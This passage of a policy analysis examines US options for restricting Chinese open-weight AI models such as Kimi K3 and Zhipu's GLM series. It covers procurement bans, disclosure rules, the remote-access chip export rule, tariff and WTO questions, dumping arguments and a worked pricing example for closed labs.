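The government has the clearest authority over its own purchases. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek does not cover national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny. The order does not cover Moonshot either, so it would not stop our company from selling a K3-based product to a civilian agency.

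Two proposals would change that. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar the whole federal government from buying or using models made by "foreign entities of concern". The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to issue instructions, and agencies would have to remove covered AI applications they already had. The bill has limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Zhou explains that it would also cover American software that relies on a restricted model, so a company could lose federal sales even if it ran K3 entirely on American servers.

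Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from procuring, deploying or using models associated with DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. This list differs from the one in the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which also accused StepFun of distillation. As of mid-October neither proposal had become law.

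Section 1651 is meant to stop suppliers from escaping the ban by renaming a model. It covers derivative models whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. The methods it lists for making derivatives are fine-tuning (further training), distillation, quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely to save memory) and merging. If our company compressed K3 to fit its servers, the result would still be a restricted model.

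The harder cases involve distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama model that it had trained on R1's answers. These models have an American structure and starting weights and partly Chinese training data, and they look like derivative models under section 1651. But many developers use several models to write small portions of their training data. Whether the resulting model is a derivative then depends on how much counts as "substantially", and inspecting the finished weights will rarely show whether it qualifies.

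The government has trouble applying such tests even to its own software. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

A contractor that cannot trace every component may find it simplest to drop Chinese models throughout the company, even for non-government work. Zhou expects this chilling effect among federal suppliers, defence contractors and firms in regulated industries. A procurement ban may therefore affect much more than government systems, but only at companies with government business, not among the start-ups and hobbyists who make up much of the models' user base.

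### Disclosure and warnings

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed discouraging private-sector use by requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne describes the aim as a "name and shame" campaign that avoids new restrictions, which could anger industry or Beijing. As of 20 November, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

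Disclosure would put the most pressure on companies with a public brand. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, responded to the report by stressing that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that its few Chinese models run through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, said it had substantially retrained the Qwen model it uses and runs it on its own infrastructure. Both companies evidently thought their use of Qwen needed explaining. A firm that sells software to other businesses under its own name would feel less pressure, and may not know what its suppliers use.

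Customers would also learn little about risk from the label. A company that sends personal data to a server in China would carry the same label as one that runs a retrained model on its own machines, unless the rule required companies to say how they use the model. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the plan and argued that risks remain even when American companies host the models.

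The government can warn companies about a model without adopting a rule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, predicted in July that the administration might create diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models instead of banning them. Stout, who reports the prediction, objects that this would amount to protection without the evidence of underpricing and injury that a trade case requires. Companies would also have nothing to challenge in court, since a warning is not binding.

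Events since July fit Ball's prediction fairly well. Officials have threatened sanctions but not imposed them, and they published the September advisory. House committee chairmen have investigated three named companies. A lawyer advising a large firm could reasonably say that K3 is legal today but might be expensive to remove in a year. Lawfare reports that more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

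It is less clear whether the warnings have reduced use. AsiaOne reports that the three most used models on the routing platform OpenRouter in October, measured by tokens, were Chinese. OpenRouter's users look for cheap models and are probably the last to respond to official disapproval. Banks and hospitals may have avoided Chinese models without any count recording it.

### What happened to Zhipu

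Zhipu's case is the most direct evidence on blacklisting an open-weight developer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu has since released stronger models, including GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3, announced in August. By late October anyone could download the weights of both.

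The listing had a limited effect on Zhipu's access to advanced AI chips. Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China already needs a licence for them, even for use outside China, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May. Zhipu therefore faces much the same restrictions on these chips as an unlisted rival such as Moonshot. The listing adds a licence requirement for everything else the export rules cover, including ordinary servers and commercial software.

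Since January 2026, being on the Entity List has also shut Zhipu out of one new source of chips. The licensing conditions for certain AI chips sold to China (Federal Register, 2026) require buyers to screen their customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, which include companies on the list. Zhipu therefore may not rent time on those chips, though an unlisted developer might do so lawfully. Zhipu has turned at least partly to Chinese hardware, and said in January 2026 that it had trained its GLM-Image model on Huawei chips.

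Zhipu's business grew after the United States blacklisted it. The prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale reported revenue of 191 million yuan for the first half of 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, though its losses were still far larger than its revenue. Most of its customers were in China, where an American blacklist does not stop anyone from buying a Chinese model and may even make the model more attractive.

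American controls on other companies may also have helped Zhipu. On 15 June 2026, three days after the directive that led Anthropic to disable its models, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% in Hong Kong. 金融界's *智谱一度飙升48%！海外顶尖模型遭出口管制，AI国产替代逻辑再被引爆* (2026), a Chinese financial report, attributed the jump to investors who expected Chinese firms to replace Claude. Zhipu had just opened GLM-5.2 to all subscribers of its coding service. The one-day rise doesn't show how many customers moved.

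Some users outside China still used GLM models despite the listing. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware after the July break-in, and the intruder who attacked South Korean banks used GLM-5.3.

Zhipu's case shows that a listed company can keep publishing models and that Americans can keep using them, but not how good its models would have been without the listing. Zhipu might have used American servers and suppliers to train larger models sooner, or it might have relied on them and developed less of its own technology. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which BIS has not listed, are a poor comparison because they face the same chip restrictions and differ from Zhipu in money, staff and strategy. US agencies also accuse all three of distilling American models, which may have helped each to a different degree. A useful test would compare each company's computing power before and after January 2025,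 but the companies do not publish those figures.

Beijing has more direct power over Zhipu's releases than Washington does. In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies for cybersecurity, including tools that search for software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies would have to register specified exports in advance until the ministries finished the full catalogue. If the ministries applied such rules to model weights, they could stop a release before anyone had a copy.

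### The rule on rented chips

Washington can still try to slow the next model by restricting access to the computers used to train it. Until November, the export rules had a large gap because they covered shipping chips but generally not renting them. A Chinese developer that could not import advanced Nvidia servers could rent them from a data centre in another country. According to Stout, Michael Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand.

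Under the interim rule that took effect on 19 November, sellers and owners of advanced AI chips need a licence to export or transfer them if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if an owner later changes a data centre's use. It covers all Chinese companies, whether or not BIS has listed them.

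"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same score and together total about 2.7 times the threshold. The threshold would therefore cover a training run of that size in one data centre, while jobs below it would be allowed.

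BIS counts data centres that share resources over a network as a single unit, which makes it harder to divide a job among nearby buildings. A developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected companies. That would be enough to answer customers' requests or run small experiments, but it would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

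The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule describes these countries as unusually risky for diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users.

Enforcement depends on what sellers know about their customers' customers. The Singapore company Megaspeed, which the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and was still pursuing the case with the Justice Department in November 2026. Commerce also seems not to have led work on the new rule, since BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and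 the National Security Council had directed and written it.

The rule does not affect our company, which is headquartered in the United States and already has a copy of K3. It could make K3's successor slower or more expensive to build. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. Any effect on new models is therefore unlikely to appear before the spring.

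## Can a tariff work on a product that is given away?

A tariff is a tax on an import, normally a percentage of its price. An open-weight model costs nothing to download, so a 100% tariff on the file would raise no revenue. But developers charge for access to the same model through their own APIs, and a government could try to tax those fees.

Suppose an American company sends 10 billion tokens a month through a Chinese model, which it can get in three ways. The prices in this table are invented.

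| How the company gets the model | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill | Monthly bill with a 100% duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese host's API | $0.50 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| American host | $0.70 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Free download | Nothing for the file | The cost of its own machines | Unchanged |

If the company was using the Chinese API, the duty would push it to the American host. It would pay 40% more to use the same Chinese model, and the government would collect nothing. Any duty above 40% would have the same result, because a 40% duty raises the Chinese host's price to the American host's $0.70.

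After the switch, the company's prompts would no longer go to China, and the developer would lose $5,000 a month that could have helped pay for its next model. But an American developer would gain a customer only if its own model became the better deal. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts the price of Kimi K3's API at a third of Claude Fable 5's. A 100% duty would raise K3's price to two-thirds of Fable's, and a 200% duty would make the prices equal, but neither would apply to American hosts of K3.

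US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has said his office is "taking a very close look" at how China spreads its AI. OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, which quotes him, argues that tariffs would work better on Chinese electric cars than on Chinese AI.

### Is a download an import?

Even the duty on the API would be hard to impose under current law. The US tariff schedule, which lists goods and their duty rates, excludes "telecommunications transmissions". Congress could remove that exclusion, but customs officers would still need to know what had arrived, when, from which country and what it was worth. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists these among the problems facing any country that wants to tax electronic transmissions.

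Open weights make it harder to determine a product's value, when it was imported and where it came from. Customs officers normally start from the price the buyer paid, which here is zero. The moment of import is unclear because Moonshot can upload a model to an American website once, and thousands of Americans can then copy it without anything else crossing the border. To determine origin, officials would have to decide whether a Qwen model that an American firm had retrained was still Chinese, and whether a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained was still American.

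Indonesia has come closest to charging a duty on software and other digital goods sent electronically. In 2018 it created a tariff heading for them but set the rate at zero. It has since promised the United States that it will abolish the heading.

### The lapsed WTO moratorium

From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise lapsed in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Cameroon could not agree to renew it. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the deal. In May, Turkey dropped its objection to a temporary extension, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum* (2026). The General Council met again in October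 but reached no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The moratorium's lapse changed less than it might seem. Jose describes the moratorium as soft law, because members could not bring a WTO case over a breach. Members had also never agreed on what it covered. Some developing countries thought it protected only the signal that carries a film or a program, which left them free to tax the content, while the United States and others thought it protected both. Members still have not settled whether a transmission counts as a good or a service.

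Since 8 May, 23 WTO members by Jose's count, including the United States, have promised not to charge each other customs duties on electronic transmissions. Digital Policy Alert's *WTO members joint statement on maintaining the moratorium on customs duties* does not list China among them. China supports a separate agreement among 67 members, which the United States says is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States has therefore made no promise to China that would rule out a duty on Chinese models.

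A Chinese developer could still benefit from the American pact by serving US customers from Singapore, which is a member. Customs officers would then have to decide whether the output of a Chinese model running on a Singaporean server came from China or Singapore.

A duty would also undercut American trade policy. Jose notes that Washington has been threatening tariffs on other products to get trading partners to rule out digital duties permanently. The United States exports a lot of software and streaming, so it could lose far more than it gained if other governments followed its example.

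### Which laws could support a duty?

The president can no longer use IEEPA to impose tariffs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the government had called tariffs a lesser form of its power to prohibit imports, but the Court found them different in kind. The president may therefore be able to use IEEPA to forbid Americans to buy access to Moonshot's API, but not to impose a 10% tariff on those purchases.

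Other statutes do authorise tariffs, but most of them apply to physical goods:

- **Section 232** lets the president restrict imports of an article that threatens national security, after a Commerce Department investigation.
- **Section 338** allows duties of up to 50% on goods from countries that discriminate against American commerce. President Trump first used it in July 2026, against Canada, according to a trade report from the Japanese agency JETRO (2026).
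- **Section 301**, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices, allows duties on goods and also fees or restrictions on services. It is the best fit for a charge on a Chinese-hosted API, though the customer could still avoid the charge by switching to an American host.

Anti-dumping and countervailing duties apply to "merchandise". In a 2009 case, American utilities had supplied raw uranium to a French company and paid it to enrich the material. The importers argued that they were buying a service, but the Supreme Court let the Commerce Department treat the transaction as a sale of goods. Enriched uranium is a physical product, however, and nobody has extended the ruling to a file or an API response.

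Even if the law covered downloads, the duty on a free one would be hard to calculate. The Commerce Department calculates the dumping margin as (normal value − export price) ÷ export price. Normal value is usually the price in the exporter's home market, but for China the department generally estimates it from the cost of the inputs in another country. In the invented example, an estimate of $0.80 for the API would give a margin of (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 60%. The duty would raise the price to $0.80, and the customer would again move to the American host at $0.70. For a free download, the export price is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The department could instead charge a fixed sum per copy, but it would need a way to count the copies.

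### Taking distillation to the trade commission

Some critics of a ban would treat the distillation dispute as an ordinary intellectual property case. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls a ban an abuse of national security law to enforce one company's property rights, and recommends that an American lab with a complaint go to the International Trade Commission. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the commission can block infringing imports and order companies to stop selling those already in the country.

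The proposal has one legal advantage. In 2011, in a case about railway wheels, the federal appeals court that reviews the commission's decisions held that the commission could act on trade secrets stolen in China. But a 2015 ruling by the same court is an obstacle. ClearCorrect, a Texas company, 3D-printed clear plastic dental aligners using digital models of patients' teeth, which its affiliate in Pakistan designed and sent over the internet. The commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files because they infringed a rival's patents. The court overturned the order by two votes to one, holding that the "articles" in section 337 are material things and that the commission has no power over electronic transmissions.

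Downloaded weights are much like ClearCorrect's files, so the commission almost certainly cannot exclude them. It might be able to exclude a phone, robot or server that arrived with the model already installed. The American lab would still have to prove an unfair act, such as theft of a trade secret, and the accused developer would reply that the lab had sold its model's answers to its customers. Courts have yet to settle whether distilling those answers in breach of the terms of service is theft of a trade secret. Congress would have to change the word "articles" in section 337 for it to cover downloaded weights.

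### Are the models being dumped?

Stout reads Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's talk of theft as an accusation of dumping. As an economic argument, it has four premises:

1. Chinese developers charge less than their models cost.
2. Their prices injure American developers.
3. The developers or the Chinese government intend this.
4. Once American rivals are weak, the Chinese side can raise prices and recover its losses.

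An anti-dumping case requires proof only of unfairly low prices and injury to a domestic industry. Intent and the recovery of losses matter in cases of predatory pricing, the antitrust offence of selling below cost to drive out competitors. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiff in such a case must show a realistic prospect that the seller will recover its losses, because otherwise customers benefit from low prices at the seller's expense.

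Whether a model is priced below cost depends on which costs are counted. Making another copy of a file costs almost nothing, so a free download is not priced below the cost of the copy. It is far below the average cost if that includes training, but the same is true of any free software once development is included. For an API, if American hosts can profitably run the same weights for about what the Chinese developer charges, the developer's price covers the cost of running the model. Moonshot says it increased its computing efficiency by 250% on K3, which, if accurate, could explain part of its low price.

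Accusing a developer of distillation also weakens the case that it is dumping. A developer that saved money by copying American models has lower costs, so it can charge less without selling at a loss. An American lab could still object to the copying, but that complaint would be separate from dumping.

**State support.** The foreword to the House Committee on Homeland Security report says that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The subsidies for computing are the easiest to put figures on. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes vouchers that Chinese cities give AI firms towards their computing bills:

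| Programme | Money | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, first batch (March 2025) | Nearly 200 million yuan, shared by about 40 firms | Up to 10 million yuan each |
| Yizhuang zone, Beijing | 100 million yuan a year | 30% of costs, or 40% on Chinese chips, up to 20 million yuan each |
| Hangzhou | 250 million yuan a year | 20% of costs, or 30% on Chinese chips |

These vouchers add up to about 550 million yuan, or roughly $80 million. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek alone was seeking at least $12 billion in October, about 150 times as much, in a round backed by Tencent, a private Chinese technology company. The vouchers could matter a lot to a small firm but cannot explain the prices of the largest developers. State investment funds may give more, but American law treats a government's purchase of shares as a subsidy only if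 it departs from the usual practice of private investors, so a state fund's investment in DeepSeek on the same terms as Tencent's would probably not count.

Countervailing duties are the usual remedy for subsidies, but like anti-dumping duties they apply only to merchandise, and a free file has no price to tax. Sun also argues that tighter export controls make the vouchers more effective, because firms that cannot get American chips depend more on subsidised Chinese ones.

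An anti-dumping complaint would need to identify the American industry that makes a similar product and show that the imports injured it. If that means open-weight models, the House committees found no American model that competes on price and performance. The law also covers imports that hold back the creation of an industry, but the complainants would have to show that cheap Chinese models had done so. If the industry includes closed models, their developers would have to show lost sales or lower prices, though lower prices benefit their customers.

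The House chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which seems to mean making it hard for customers to leave. This is good evidence that Beijing wants foreigners to depend on Chinese models, but weaker evidence of why a particular company publishes its weights. Stout notes that even Dean Ball, who sees aggressive exporting in the strategy, calls it partly an unintended result of American export controls. A company short of chips cannot serve the whole world from its own computers, but it can let others run its model.

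### Could the developers recover their losses later?

Stout accepts that the dumping claim is worth testing, but he thinks it nearly fails for free models. A laboratory that has given away its weights will struggle to raise prices enough to recover its investment, because customers already have the product.

Suppose the old model costs $0.70 per million tokens, and the developer closes its next one and charges $3.00. Customers can stay with the old model, so they will pay at most $0.70 plus whatever the improvement is worth to them. Rival Chinese developers may also still publish their weights, and American developers can return to the market if prices rise.

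No one seems to have answered Stout directly, but the House chairmen's point about the new licence terms for some large commercial users is in effect a reply. American and Chinese companies have both used such terms before. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and Alibaba set the limit at 100 million for some Qwen models. The MIT licence on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has no such limit.

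Licences could still bring in substantial money if they apply to hosts. According to Xinhua, Moonshot's statement on K3 lets developers use the model freely for internal research and in products they sell to end users. The listed uses do not include hosting K3 and selling access to it. If Moonshot charged American hosts a fee, it would earn money from customers who never use its API. But Washington could block those payments, whereas a free download involves no payment to block.

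Beijing could also help developers recover their losses by stopping open releases altogether, so that the first Chinese developer to charge would not be undercut by a Chinese rival's free model. The limits on foreign access that it has reportedly considered could have a similar effect. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted such a change since January 2025, yet the releases have continued. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for security and "controllability". Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Older weights would remain available after any restriction, though they would lose value as newer models improved.

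Customers might also find it hard to switch. A firm that only sends requests to a hosted model can often switch quickly, but one that has trained a derivative model on its own data would have to repeat that work. The chairmen say replacing a derivative model can take months. This gives the developer some power over existing customers, but not much over new ones.

The Chinese government may not need to recover the money from the models themselves. Luong argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. If so, the return could come from factories that use the models. Wider use could also increase demand for Chinese chips and cloud services. This is the most plausible answer to Stout, because a government can accept losses in one industry for gains in another. It is also hard to test, since almost any loss could be excused by a benefit somewhere else. Officials making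 this case would need to show that the gains depend on foreign adoption, because Chinese factories could use the models even if nobody abroad did.

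## Who would gain and who would pay if foreign open models were restricted?

Open-weight models can save money even for companies that don't use them, because closed suppliers have to set prices that keep customers from leaving. If Washington made Chinese open models harder to get, their users would pay more, and so would many customers of closed labs who had no plans to switch.

### What a closed lab can charge

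In a hypothetical market, a closed lab sells a model that costs it $3 per million tokens to run, while hosting companies sell a weaker open model for $2. Every customer buys a million tokens of one or the other. The closed model's extra quality is worth nothing to a firm that sorts emails and $12 to one that writes difficult software. Other customers' valuations are spread evenly between those amounts.

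If the lab charges P, a customer will buy from it when the extra quality is worth at least P − 2, the difference in price. The share of customers who meet that test is (12 − (P − 2)) ÷ 12, or (14 − P) ÷ 12. The lab earns P − 3 on each of them, so its profit per customer in the market is:

(P − 3) × (14 − P) ÷ 12

The lab's profit is zero at a price of $3, which only covers its cost, and at $14, where nobody buys. Profit peaks halfway between, at $8.50. At that price, the customers who value the extra quality at $6.50 or more buy, and they make up 5.5 ÷ 12, or 46%, of the market. The lab makes a profit of $252 for every 100 customers in the market.

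Now suppose a restriction removes the $2 model, and the best open option left costs $5. The same steps give a profit of (P − 3) × (17 − P) ÷ 12, which peaks at a price of $10. The 58% of customers who value the extra quality at $5 or more buy from the lab, which makes $408, about 62% more than before. It gains customers because its price rose by $1.50, while the price of the best open option rose by $3.

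| Customers | Out of 100 | Price before | Price after | What each loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with an open model | 42 | $2 | $5 | $3 |
| Move from open to closed | 12 | $2 | $10 | $1.50 to $3, after allowing for the better model |
| Stay with the closed lab | 46 | $8.50 | $10 | $1.50 |

Together the 100 customers lose about $222, and the lab gains $156. Whether the other $66 is lost depends on why the open option became more expensive. It is lost if the replacement costs $3 more to run or if the extra $3 goes to legal checks. But if the replacement is as cheap to run as the Chinese model and an American seller keeps the $3 as profit, that seller gains $125. Customers still lose $222, but sellers together gain about $59 more than that. This net gain is possible because the lab was charging far above its cost, so some customers were using the weaker model even though the better one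 was worth the extra cost of running it. A supporter of restrictions could fairly cite this result, but only after showing that an equally cheap American replacement exists.

The example leaves out several things that would change the numbers. It has a single closed lab, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete, and that competition would limit the price rise. Customers in the example also buy a fixed amount, but in practice many would use less AI at higher prices. A lab short of computing power might also be unable to serve the extra customers.

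The lab would gain less from a milder restriction. A duty that only moved customers from a Chinese host to an American one, at a price 40% higher, would raise the price of the open model from $2 to $2.80. The lab's best price would then be $8.90, and its profit would rise by 15% instead of 62%.

### Price per token and price per job

According to Ben Thompson's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Stratechery, 2026), Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 and $30. K3 is therefore 40% cheaper for the text a customer sends and 50% cheaper for the text the model returns. This probably explains why Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) put its cost about 40% lower, while the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, put it at half.

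The price of a finished job may differ much less than the price per token. A job with nine input tokens for every output token would cost $4.20 per million tokens on K3 and $7.50 on Sol. K3 would lose that advantage if it needed about 1.8 times as many tokens for the same work. Thompson reports that K3 uses significantly more tokens than Sol, enough in his view to cancel the difference. Dean Ball, an executive at K3's competitor OpenAI, also found K3 "very token hungry" in his post of 17 July 2026, though he had used it only a little. Neither gives a measured ratio.

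Smaller Chinese models offer larger savings on routine work. A representative of the Chinese developer MiniMax claimed that its M3 model handles repetitive, high-volume coding at a tenth of the cost, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). This is a sales claim about the kind of task that suits the model best. In the UK institute's hacking tests, however, the cost gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus was even wider, although DeepSeek achieved less.

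K3 ranked first in front-end coding, but that is only one measure of its quality. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that its benchmark scores overstate its ability and that it would usually do worse than the top closed models in practice. He also thought it was too expensive to replace the small open models. Ball rated it equal to the best public models of early 2026, which is consistent with the lag of several months that the government testers found for other Chinese models.

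That lag affects closed labs' profits. If the open model in the example improved until customers valued the closed one's extra quality at $0 to $6 instead of $0 to $12, the lab's best price would fall from $8.50 to $5.50, and its profit by 59%. A ban on Chinese models would tend to raise both, because the best permitted open model would be worse and more expensive. The top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the ranking that the House committees consulted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

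Thompson doubts that open models currently set the price of closed ones. Customers want more frontier AI than the labs have the computing power to supply, so the labs can charge far more than they otherwise would. He suspects that Chinese models are no cheaper to run and only look cheap beside those inflated prices. If he is right, Chinese competition will matter more once the shortage eases. Restricting Chinese models could still raise prices during the shortage, since the customers who lost them would bid for the same scarce supply.

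### How easily customers switch

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of tokens on the routing platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That was a fast change, even for a platform whose users shop around. According to TechCentral.ie, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money.

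People who work inside a lab's own product are less likely to switch. Thompson finds that users tend to stay with the coding tool they start with, whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and expects less technical users to be even more loyal. He also observes that most demand today is for Anthropic and OpenAI specifically.

The best evidence on how hard it would be to give up Chinese models comes from DoorDash, the food delivery company. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. At that minimum, all 25 would cost only $125,000, so the number of families is a poor measure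 of how much DoorDash depends on them.

Airbnb has more to replace. Its customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere would have to find another base model for Composer 2 and repeat its own training. None of the three companies has published an estimate of what replacement would cost.

Start-ups make the strongest claims of harm. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, and 178 other founders and companies wrote to the administration on 22 July. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, according to JP Schnapper-Casteras, a venture investor writing for the Atlantic Council. The survey covered founders in Y Combinator's network, and the open-weight models they use may not be Chinese. Suhail Doshi, of the start-up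 Particle, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die", CEPA reports.

DoorDash's experience suggests that a ban is unlikely to immediately bankrupt firms that only send requests to a model, since most could change supplier quickly. A higher bill could still bankrupt a start-up with thin margins and little cash. The signatories' better argument is that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not pay. A start-up in Berlin could keep using the $2 model while its rival in Boston paid $5.

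### Would open models discourage investment at the frontier?

If closed labs lose profit to open models, they may have less money and less reason to build the next generation. Ball argued this in his July post, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips.

Suppose a lab spends $6 billion training a model, then earns $1 billion a month from it after running costs until an open model catches up. If that takes eight months, the lab finishes $2 billion ahead. If it takes five, the lab is $1 billion short, and its investors may refuse to pay for the next model. In practice some customers would stay after the open model arrived, so the lab would earn more than this, but a few months' lead can still determine whether it recovers its training cost.

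Ball also predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end with the state providing AI as a public service. Stout answers that markets supply plenty of free goods. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows does, yet it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. Companies paid to develop it because they sold products that went with it. On this view, free models would move profits to applications, data and distribution without ending investment.

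Stout is wrong that Ball contradicts himself by treating the frontier as valuable while expecting free models to destroy the incentive to reach it. A new capability can be worth a great deal to the public even if the lab that created it earns too little to cover the cost, which is the usual argument for patents. The Linux comparison doesn't fully solve this incentive problem, since it assumes that companies with other products to sell would pay for frontier training runs, and Stout offers no evidence that they would. But Ball's argument applies to strong open models from any country, so it gives no reason to restrict only Chinese ones.

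Thompson answers the objection more directly. He expects the market for running models to grow faster than the cost of training them, so labs could cover training costs by selling more at lower prices. He also thinks labs could profit even if customers saw rival models as interchangeable. In his example, three suppliers make the same product for $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and demand is high enough that even the highest-cost supplier finds buyers. All three charge $20, so the lowest-cost supplier earns $10 a unit. Thompson believes Anthropic and OpenAI are probably among the cheapest producers of frontier-quality AI, though he has no cost figures to prove it.

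So far investment has kept rising while Chinese models have gained users. Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion in 2026 and expect total capital spending above $1 trillion in 2027. But cloud companies can also earn money by hosting open models, so their spending is a weak test of Ball's claim about frontier labs.

Venture capital is a closer test. OpenAI and Anthropic together received more than 60% of the money that venture investors committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Investors had kept funding the labs after the shock of DeepSeek's R1. But these commitments came before the release of K3, which Axios described as the first major crack in the labs' promise of easy returns.

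Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the labs as loss-making and say revenue lags behind spending. Such companies depend on investors who expect high profits later, and a strong free rival could lower those expectations before it took many customers. On the evidence to mid-2026, open models had not noticeably slowed frontier investment. Ball's case would be stronger if investors began offering the labs less money or worse terms each time a strong open model came out.

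### Who took which side

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July, and more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed it. Nvidia's copy lists the first 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. The signatories asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools. They opposed "premature restrictions" on open models and defended distillation as a normal technique, but wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address unlawful extraction.

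The word "China" does not appear in Microsoft's copy of the letter, so a company could sign it and still support action against Moonshot or DeepSeek. Just Security treats this letter and the start-ups' letter of 22 July as one, but the start-ups made a more specific request for continued access to models already available worldwide.

**Nvidia** sells chips to companies that run open models and to those that run closed ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his first post on X to share the letter, according to Fortune (2026), and told Axios that excellent open models "should be used". Nvidia might not lose many sales under a ban, because customers who switched from K3 to a closed model would still need chips, many of them Nvidia's. A ban would probably hurt its bargaining power more, because a few very large labs can demand better terms than thousands of smaller buyers.

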